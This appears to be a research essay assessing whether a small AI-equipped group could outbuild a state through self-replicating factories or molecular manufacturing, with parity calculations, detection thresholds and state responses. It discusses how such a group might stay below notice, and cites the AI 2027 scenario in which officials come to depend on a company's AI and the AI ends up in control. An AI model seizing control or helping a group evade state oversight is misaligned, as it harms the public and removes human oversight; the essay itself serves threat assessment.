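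American and British ownership reviews are of limited use because a group that pays for everything itself would not trigger them. The American committee that reviews foreign investment can block a foreign buyer, and British law requires investors to get approval before they take a stake of more than 25% in certain advanced-robotics companies.

The American rules also focus on foreign products. The FCC's military-grade proposal exempts drones made in the United States, and none of these measures tracks how fast a company's factories grow. So a domestic company could become very large before any of them applied to it, though it would still need permits, a grid connection and explosives licences.

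### When a company would draw attention

Unitree gives a rough idea of the size at which a civilian robot maker becomes a national concern. By Denain and Rivière's figures, it made about 32,000 four-legged robots in 2025, or about 40% of the world's 81,000. The example group would own that many robots after five doublings. But Unitree was listed over its alleged ties to China's military, so an American company of the same size might attract less suspicion.

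The threshold also rises as the market grows. A group that made 16,000 humanoids in 2025 would have matched the world's output that year, but China's industry ministry expects China alone to make more than six times as many in 2026.

Utilities and large suppliers would probably notice the group by its fourth or fifth doubling, and security officials by its sixth to eighth. These ranges are judgements. Weapons could draw attention at any size, as they did for Foundation when it had only a handful of robots. Officials who noticed the group might still mistake it for an ordinary thriving manufacturer, and might even offer it a tax break.

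Starting with $200 million, the group needs 10.4 doublings to match Polish manufacturing and 14.7 to match American manufacturing. If officials become concerned at the eighth doubling and the group doubles yearly, they have more than two years before it matches Poland and almost seven before it matches the United States. If it doubles every two months, they have about five months before it matches Poland and 13 before it matches the United States. Starting with more money would not help the group stay unnoticed. With $10 billion, it would begin at the size the $200 million group reaches after more than five doublings, and its first orders for land, power and machinery would be large enough to attract attention.

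## Allowing for states that automate too

So far the group has been chasing a fixed target, as if a state would keep the same factories for years while somebody else's doubled. But a state can automate as well. If both sides grow at steady rates,

time to parity = ln(state's capacity / group's capacity) / (group's growth rate − state's growth rate)

If the two rates are equal, the gap never closes.

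Suppose the state has 500 times as much industry as the group, which is roughly how American manufacturing compares with a $10 billion seed. The group doubles every six months and starts a year before the state. After that year it has grown fourfold, and the state is 125 times larger. The state then starts doubling every year. Because the group quadruples in the same time, the state's lead halves each year, and the group catches up after about seven more years. The total is eight years, compared with four and a half if the state had not grown. If the state instead matches the group's growth rate, it stays 125 times larger.

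The table gives the total time to parity for other combinations, still with a one-year head start.

| State's doubling time | Group doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 9 years | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 11.6 years | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 16.9 years | 5.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | Never | 8 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 months | Never | Never | 1.7 years |

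The state's growth would hardly matter to a group that doubled every two months, but that group would need technology that nobody has. Whether a group that doubles yearly ever catches up depends on how fast the state grows.

States would probably start slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in four years and again in the next two. If all of a state's industry grew at that pace and then doubled every year, a group doubling every six months would catch up after five years. A group doubling every year would narrow the gap to 16-fold by the seventh year and then stop gaining. Assuming this growth for all industry favors the group, because machinery and metals, which a state needs most for making weapons, grow much faster than electricity in the same model.

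Taking the two growth rates from different studies can be misleading. RAND, an American research institute, ran simulations in which embracing AI agents made an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If that meant 6% a year, the state's economy would double every 12 years, and the group would catch up almost as quickly as if the state stood still. But RAND's figure is for an entire economy, companies included, so using it for the state and Binder's for the group assumes that robots will work well only for the group.

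### Could a lead keep growing?

Growth rates may not stay steady. In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and the leader's economy is 50% larger. At 3% annual growth, the leader is 14 years ahead. It keeps that lead as growth speeds up, so once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead and its economy is 128 times as large.

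This argument works against a small group. At 3% growth, a group with 1/500 of the state's industry is about 210 years behind on the same growth path, and acceleration would widen the gap. The group needs a faster growth path than the state's, which requires better AI or better production methods.

Trade makes a small group's position worse. Davidson points out that countries that trade with each other grow together, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. It could pass half if AI raised its share the way the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's, which grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A small group has a tiny share and has to buy from the economies it hopes to overtake.

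The leader could also try to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if its government made a large effort to block sales its own companies wanted to make. A single company has an advantage here because its managers can refuse to sell, but they can't stop other companies from selling similar technology.

Davidson's other route to dominance is space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources could make a temporary lead permanent. It is an open question whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources. A Forethought podcast on this lists some possible advantages of going first, such as taking scarce orbital slots and using material already in space. But a group would have to launch a lot of machinery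 before it could use that material, and it could not hide the launches. SpaceX already puts most of the world's cargo into orbit, partly from US government launch sites.

Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention. That is reasonable in an essay about economics, and a nuclear-armed country could deter most attacks anyway. A small group could not, so the essay is much weaker evidence that a company could outbuild a state than that another country could.

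### How quickly others would copy

In the example that takes eight years in total, the group's factories have to keep doubling twice as fast as the state's for seven years. If the state copies any of the group's technology in that time, the difference in speed narrows.

Davidson expects a lot of copying. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, for example, who would then build the new robots in Germany. Anyone who bought a robot could take it apart to see how it works. Even an announcement can help rivals. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time, and Davidson thinks this made similar models much easier to build.

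A commenter on LessWrong objected that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. Foreign engineers would need months to understand a new robot, and if the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, the robot would be obsolete before they finished. Spying would also become harder once AI did all the sensitive work, because there would be no employees to recruit as spies. Davidson replied that if AI can design a product 100 times faster, it should be able to copy one at least as fast, since the copier starts with more clues.

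The commenter had assumed that only the leader had superhuman AI, while Davidson had assumed that other countries had AI nearly as good. Davidson then accepted that a six-month lead during very rapid AI progress might leave Germany unable to catch up by copying. But he expects AI software progress to slow eventually, allowing others to reach about the same level. If industry still had years of growth ahead, they would have time to catch up there too. The commenter expects the leader's factories to grow so fast that the leader would already own most of the world's useful industry by then.

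The disagreement therefore depends on how many times factories can double before the AI lead ends. Even if a group that started with 1/500 of the state's industry doubled its own every month, a six-month lead would bring it to only about an eighth of the state's. With today's production methods, Davidson has the better argument.

Theft could end the lead much sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that security staff at AI companies had told him Chinese intelligence had probably already penetrated their companies. The companies could make theft harder, for instance by keeping research teams apart, but they worry that this would slow them down. A small group with no customers would find secrecy easier. But a state that did steal the group's AI would already have the factories to use it in.

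### What a state can do before parity

The parity formula assumes that the state only grows, but the state can also try to stop the group at any point. If it has a 20% chance of succeeding each year, a group that needs eight years to reach parity has a 17% chance of getting there, while one that needs four and a half years has a 37% chance.

A case from 2026 shows how quickly a government can act. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern behind it, and that the company disagreed but would comply. Because Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, it shut off both models for every customer. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's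 Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

This is strong evidence that the US government can take an AI product off the market almost overnight without a new law, but weaker evidence that the government could stop a group that uses its own AI in its own factories. The order applied to foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could presumably have kept using the models at work. To stop such a group, officials would have to seize its servers or cut off its power. A short interruption would also do the group little harm. If everything stopped for 19 days, a group that doubled every six months would end up about 7% smaller than otherwise.

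Seizing the factories would do far more. American governments can take private property for public use if they pay for it, and the Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce materials to other buyers. Sanctions law is less useful against a purely domestic group because it mainly covers property in which foreigners have an interest.

A president who acts alone can lose in court. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. But President Wilson had Congress's authority when he took over the railways in December 1917, and the government ran them for 26 months. Even eight weeks would be long enough for officials to switch off the group's machines and copy their designs. The state could then use the group's methods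 to speed up its own growth.

### Slow decisions and dependence on AI companies

Governments do not always act that fast. The Commerce Department began investigating robot imports in September 2025. President Trump declared them a threat to national security 13 months later, in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). He ordered talks, with tariffs possible after 180 days (Stan, *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*, 2026). Tariffs could therefore start in late April 2027, nearly 20 months after the investigation began. A group doubling every six months would grow about tenfold in that time.

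Policy can also change direction within weeks. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that Trump first delayed an order on voluntary reporting of new AI models, then issued a weaker one that ruled out mandatory licensing. Soon afterwards, his administration put Anthropic's models under export controls. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it. A group could take advantage of this confusion but could not rely on it, because the lack of rules also lets officials act without warning.

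Companies can influence these decisions too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive led to the June order. A well-connected group might use its contacts to protect itself or hold back a competitor, but its competitors could also report it to the White House if it seemed to be pulling ahead.

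The most serious weakness is that a state may depend on the company it needs to control. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. He could do this because other companies sold comparable AI. If only one company's AI could run the state's factories and plan its defence, cutting that company off would also slow the state's growth.

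### State robot programmes

States are already spending heavily on robots. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 and $53.6 billion for autonomous systems and drones in 2027. The second figure is more than five times a $10 billion seed, although much of it would buy finished weapons rather than factories. According to the same article, the main American weakness is that the country imports most of its ordinary industrial robots, and its researchers and manufacturers are still asking for a coherent national strategy. New tariffs might eventually encourage production at home, but at first they would make the equipment for new factories more expensive.

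China starts from a much stronger position than the United States. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000. In 2025 the Chinese government announced a fund that aims to attract about $138 billion for robotics, AI and other advanced technology over 20 years. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told executives that an arms race in robotics was coming and complained about Chinese subsidies, according to AsiaOne's *US Commerce Secretary signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026). In Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026), a Chinese industry expert replied that the robots sell well because they are competitive. The rivalry gives both governments a reason to automate faster.

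*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, takes this rivalry much further. In the version where the race continues, the United States and China both set up special economic zones in 2028. Governments waive most rules in the zones, and investors put in trillions of dollars. AI plans production and directs the people who do much of the early building. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster with help from the rest of the economy.

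At that pace, the zones would make about a million robots a month, as many as a group that started with 1,000 would own after ten doublings. The company with the best AI also builds its factories with the state's help and does not have to outgrow the state. Permits stop being an obstacle only because two governments want the factories.

The speed in the scenario is largely a guess. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues started from wartime conversions of industry and assumed that superintelligent AI could manage one about five times faster. They chose five partly because the best industrialists, such as Elon Musk, seem to build much faster than their rivals, which is thin evidence for a number so important to the scenario. The wartime record is better evidence. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled about once a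 year. They did this by converting car plants and using the country's existing steel and aluminium, an advantage that a group with few factories would not have.

### Would authoritarian states grow faster?

In its essay on types of intelligence explosion, Forethought suggests that authoritarian countries might have an advantage once AI progress depends on building things, because they can be more willing and able to expand industry quickly. It names China and Saudi Arabia as countries likely to be heavily involved. Forethought's podcast with Davidson and MacAskill also discusses whether such countries could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to human-level AI.

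Besides overriding local objections, an authoritarian government can hold down consumption. In Binder's model, consumption cuts the growth rate from 0.59 a year to 0.32. If two economies started at the same size, the one that reinvested everything would be 15 times as large as the other after ten years. China already invests about 40% of its output, far more than the United States.

Fast investment can also be wasteful. In November 2025 China's planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots, many of them very similar. Democracies can also suspend their usual procedures in an emergency, as America's wartime aircraft production shows. It therefore seems plausible that authoritarian states would lead in construction, but less certain that they would lead in technology.

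None of this helps a small group much. Even if its own government is slow, the group still has to outgrow the fastest foreign state, or that state will dominate instead. Authoritarian governments are also quick to act against powerful businesses. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history. Less than two weeks earlier, Jack Ma, who controlled the company, had criticised them in public.

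### When the group does not need parity

A group that controlled the state's AI could direct the state's factories without building its own. *AI 2027* shows how officials might let this happen. In its scenario, the government puts its own people on a committee that oversees the leading AI company and considers replacing the chief executive, but backs down when employees protest. Within months, senior officials depend on the company's AI for advice and would feel helpless without it. The AI ends up in control, but a few people with secret control over the AI could use the same dependence.

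This danger is real even if the group never doubles its factories. To judge how serious it is, an assessor should ask whether the state could switch to another supplier's AI and whether independent experts can check the AI it uses now for hidden loyalties, and should give little weight to how fast the group's factories grow.

To win, a group might also need only a small fraction of the state's industry, or a short period of superiority. In the main example, it reaches 1% of the state's capacity after about 16 months but takes eight years to reach parity. If 1% were enough to disable the state's defences, the state would have very little time to respond. The podcast with Davidson and MacAskill raises the possibility that a country with twice its rival's output could gain a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The LessWrong commenter argues that a six-month lead could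 be worth 50 years of military progress if everything moved 100 times faster than normal.

Both arguments assume that research produces working weapons almost as fast as it produces designs. The group would still have to test the weapons and make enough of them, and a nuclear-armed state could retaliate. An estimate that relies on a short lead should therefore specify the weapon, how many are needed and how long they would take to make. Without these details, it doesn't show how a group with 1% of a state's industry could overcome the response of a state with 99 times more.

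## Judging the molecular manufacturing route

Most of the obstacles described so far come from the size of ordinary industry. Steel mills can't shrink, mines take years to open, and neighbours notice power plants. Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build things by holding molecules in exact positions so that they react only where a computer directs. If a desktop device could copy itself this way from simple chemicals, a group could start in a rented laboratory and would not need a mine, a gearbox supplier or rezoning until late in its growth.

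An estimate that starts from a gram of working machines leaves out the part that takes the most time, which is developing the first device. Growing from a gram to a thousand tonnes is a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. That takes 30 hours if each copy takes an hour, and 30 days if each takes a day. If the first device took ten years to develop, the difference between hourly and daily copying would change the total time by less than 1%.

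### What Drexler proposed

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a molecular "assembler" as a box with a robot arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in molecules, and a tape controls where the arm puts them. Freitas and Merkle reprint the passage.

Like the miniature Autofac machine shop, the arm is fast because it travels a shorter distance. It is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could move about fifty million times as often, but Drexler assumed only a million moves a second. At one atom per move, a system of a billion atoms would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 68 billion copies, weighing little more than a milligram in total. If the doubling continued, the total would reach a ton within a day of the start.

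In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler distinguished this early picture from his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), where a factory replaces the floating assemblers. Tiny machines make blocks, larger ones join them, and so on through ten stages. Freitas and Merkle explain that the factory would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of products an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

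Phoenix (2003) worked out such a factory in more detail in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. A single "fabricator" placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make one gram, so the factory needs an enormous number of them. Each makes a block 200 nanometres wide. Robots then join eight blocks into a larger one, and repeat this with the larger blocks until, after 19 rounds, they have a cube about 10 cm wide. According to Freitas and Merkle, the factory might weigh 10 kg or less and duplicate itself in as little as 12 hours. The blogger selenite0 thinks the basic design could work, but only with a lot of supporting equipment and not at that speed.

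Phoenix assumes that a working fabricator already exists. Even then, a cube of that size contains 2⁵⁷ blocks, so the number of fabricators would have to double about 57 times before they could make all the blocks in one cycle. At 12 hours per doubling, the copying would take about a month. Phoenix writes that nobody can estimate the full time with any certainty, because engineers would also have to debug and redesign the factory as it grew.

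In their 2004 paper *Safe exponential manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't require machines that roam free and copy themselves. A fixed factory can build another one while depending on people for power, instructions and chemicals. This is a good answer to fears of runaway replicators, but Phoenix's colleague Mike Treder noted in Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern* that "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." The need for supplies would do little to restrain a small group that controlled them.

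### Would the chemistry work?

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains his exchange of letters with Drexler. Smalley first objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control each atom, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He argued that atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so the machine only has to position the molecule, much as an enzyme does.

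Smalley then asked what would replace the enzyme. Enzymes work in water, he said, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that exact positioning prevents most unwanted encounters, and that if a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can change the conditions or aim for a different product. In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

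The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that the US Congress requested, found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems could not be reliably predicted. It also noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

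Experiments by Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) support Drexler's side of the argument about whether positioning can control a reaction. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, they report placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, in a vacuum and without enzymes. They work at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that hopes to sell this kind of manufacturing.

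Their microscope reverses the usual arrangement, so that molecules standing on a surface serve as the sharp tips and the flat end of the probe is the building site. Hydrogen covers the site, so the researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms to expose a spot to build on. They then strip a protective iodine atom from one of the molecules, which leaves a reactive pair of carbon atoms at its top. They move the site towards the carbon pair in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond forms. When they pull the site away, the molecule breaks at its weakest point and the carbon stays on the site.

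This worked in 93% of attempts at a single site. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) found that the same molecule left its carbon behind only 54% of the time on bare silicon. The company's researchers also redesigned the molecule to remove silicon atoms, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon. The new version succeeded in all 163 attempts. Both improvements came from changing the conditions, as Drexler had suggested. Smalley's warning about a short list still applies, though, because the experiments use only a few reactions.

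### How far laboratories have to go

The largest pattern Cowie and colleagues made contains 18 carbon atoms. The table compares their results with the smallest assembler Drexler described in *Nanosystems*, using figures from Freitas and Merkle.

| | Carbon placement in 2026 | Drexler's smallest assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the structure | 18 | About 20 million |
| Failed steps | About 7 in 100 | At most 1 in 100 million |
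| Moving parts | None | About 100 |

At a 7% failure rate, the chance of making 100 placements in a row without a mistake is less than one in 1,000. Some mistakes can be corrected. Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom and finished the intended pattern. But even their perfect record of 163 successes is weak evidence of a very low error rate, because they would have had about a one in five chance of achieving it if the true failure rate were 1%.

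Speed is just as far from what Drexler proposed. The CBN team takes a new image after each small approach, so one placement probably takes minutes. Placing 20 million atoms would take 38 years at one atom a minute, compared with 20 seconds at Drexler's rate of a million a second. AI can operate the microscope but has not made it fast. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules. It took more than 25 hours to build one structure, according to Adrien's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (2026).

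The CBN team also placed the carbon only at 4 degrees above absolute zero, although silicon removal worked at both 4 and 77 degrees. Each molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms, and chemists have to make the replacements. A self-copying assembler would have to refill its own tools, build parts in three dimensions, release them from the surface and fit them together so that they move.

DNA and proteins can already form much larger structures. In DNA origami, short strands fold a long one into a planned shape, typically about 100 nanometres across and containing several hundred thousand atoms. Billions of copies fold at once in a test tube. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that poor stability and the difficulty of large-scale manufacturing still limit the use of these structures. Living cells show that molecular machines can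 be accurate enough, since bacteria copy DNA with fewer than one error per 100 million letters. But the machines in cells work with soft materials in water, and a ribosome, which makes proteins, adds only about 20 building blocks a second.

AI can now design new proteins, which might lead to better tools. In his exchange with Smalley, Drexler suggested starting with molecular machines in liquid and using them to build machines that offer more control. This approach may suit a small group better than building with microscopes, because companies sell made-to-order DNA and researchers can test many designs at once. Ventura (2026) counts DNA folding and AI protein design as progress in *Engines of Creation at 40*, but still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

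In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo doubts that a fast, general replicator is possible. He argues that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because each depends on other organisms for food. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be lichen, which grows slowly. He also suggests that there may be no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms that can copy itself in practice. A factory that buys purified chemicals avoids the self-sufficiency problem, but only a working design could settle whether such an arrangement exists.

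### Building ever smaller machine shops

The physicist Richard Feynman, father of the Autofac's designer, proposed a different route in 1959. An operator would use a machine shop to build a copy a quarter of its size, then use the copy to build the next one at the same reduction. Twelve steps would shrink a one-metre machine to about 60 nanometres. He suggested making ten sets of tools at each step, since small machines use very little material. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would need less than 2% of the metal in one ordinary lathe.

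Feynman saw that errors would grow unless each shop improved its own accuracy, and that very small parts would stick together. Experience with small machines supports both concerns. Freitas and Merkle describe a working model car the size of a grain of rice, which Japanese engineers assembled by hand from 24 parts in 1994. A tenth of a microgram of lubricant made its wheel bearings seize. The car's polished surfaces were rough to about 26 nanometres, nearly half the width of Feynman's twelfth machine.

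Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* suggests starting with a full-size set of machines that can copy itself. This brings back the closure problem. Designers can't list everything the machines must make until they have finished designing them. A group following this route would have to solve that problem at full size and then check the solution at every smaller scale.

Companies are working on the larger end of this range. Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, reports that Atomic Machines raised $250 million for a system that builds micro-machines directly from code. Despite the company's name, these micro-machines are far larger than Drexler's assembler.

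### What the first device and its copies would need

The first assembler would depend on existing industry. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, it would almost certainly be a large device, perhaps a modified scanning microscope. A group would need vacuum chambers, cooling equipment, very flat silicon, specially made molecules and a lot of computing, all of which it could buy for far less than a $1 billion seed. The CBN carbon paper has 47 authors, and a group could run a laboratory of that size without attracting much attention. The slowest stage is therefore also the easiest to hide, which is the strongest point in favour of the molecular route for a small group.

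Early self-replicating machines might still need purchased parts. Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme in which tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces assemble more arms, doubling their number each round. The arms need outside power and control signals, as well as parts made with chip-making methods, so a group using them would still depend on a chip factory.

Chemicals would be cheap. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle put materials such as propane at roughly $0.10 to $0.50 a kilogram. A thousand tonnes of carbon products would need about 1,200 tonnes of propane, which would cost at most $600,000 at those prices and fit in 60 trucks.

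Energy use would be much harder to hide. Freitas and Merkle calculate a minimum of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules for each carbon atom, assuming that every new bond wastes as much energy as it contains. A kilogram of carbon has 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so assembling it takes 56 megajoules, or 15.5 kilowatt-hours. A one-kilogram factory that copied itself every hour would give off 15.5 kilowatts of heat, as much as ten domestic heaters. More efficient reactions could lower this figure, but pumps, motors and computers would add to it.

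A thousand tonnes of these factories copying themselves every 12 hours would need 1.3 gigawatts, slightly more than xAI's permanent plant in Southaven will generate. Cooling them would take about 15 tonnes of water a second if the water warmed by 20°C. Four days and eight doublings earlier, the factories would have weighed 4 tonnes and used only 5 megawatts. The group would therefore have to add nearly all of the 1.3 gigawatts in four days, whereas xAI took a month to install its first 405 megawatts of trailer-mounted turbines.

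Power would therefore slow growth well before a thousand tonnes, though with one gigawatt the group could still make about 1,500 tonnes of products a day. It could also make its own solar panels. If they were as light and productive as Binder's proposed plastic film, they would take 39 hours to generate the energy used to make them, so solar-powered factories could not double in less than about 27 hours. But generating 1.3 gigawatts would require about 8,000 acres of film, which would be visible from satellites.

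### Could AI design it with few experiments?

Davidson and Hadshar place nanotechnology last in their three stages, but they allow that AI might develop it before robot factories have spread. This might work because the physics of ordinary chemical bonds is well understood, so an AI could test millions of designs in simulation and choose only those with a large margin for error. The redesigned CBN molecule is a small example of calculation guiding design. Blue and colleagues calculated that carbon would hold the reactive pair more tightly than germanium did, made the change, and got the result they expected.

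The first argument against this route comes from the original molecule. Either of two bonds could break, and their strengths differ by only 0.03 electronvolts out of about 5.2. The researchers say that the limits of their model make the outcome hard to predict. An AI could avoid such small differences in one reaction, but an assembler needs many reactions, along with surfaces that slide, tools that refill and parts that survive heat and radiation. Small errors in a model could matter in any of these. The AI would also need instruments that do not exist yet, and it might have to build them with cruder ones.

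AI would probably greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but it is much less likely to eliminate them. The number that must happen in sequence matters most. If reaching the first assembler took 50 generations of tools and each took a month, development would last just over four years. If AI cut each generation to three days, it would last five months. A thousand laboratories working in parallel would not shorten either time if each generation could not start until the previous one was finished. Nobody knows whether the number of generations needed is closer to five or 500.

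A state with similar AI could follow the same route, with more laboratories and more power. But if the group finished a week earlier and its factories doubled every 12 hours, it would be 14 doublings ahead, with about 16,000 times as many factories as the state until power became scarce. Even a very short head start could therefore decide the outcome, so governments would need to notice progress before the first factory copied itself. The most informative signs would be a microscope that makes thousands of placements in a row without an uncorrected error, a tool that refills itself, and a moving part built entirely by positioning molecules.
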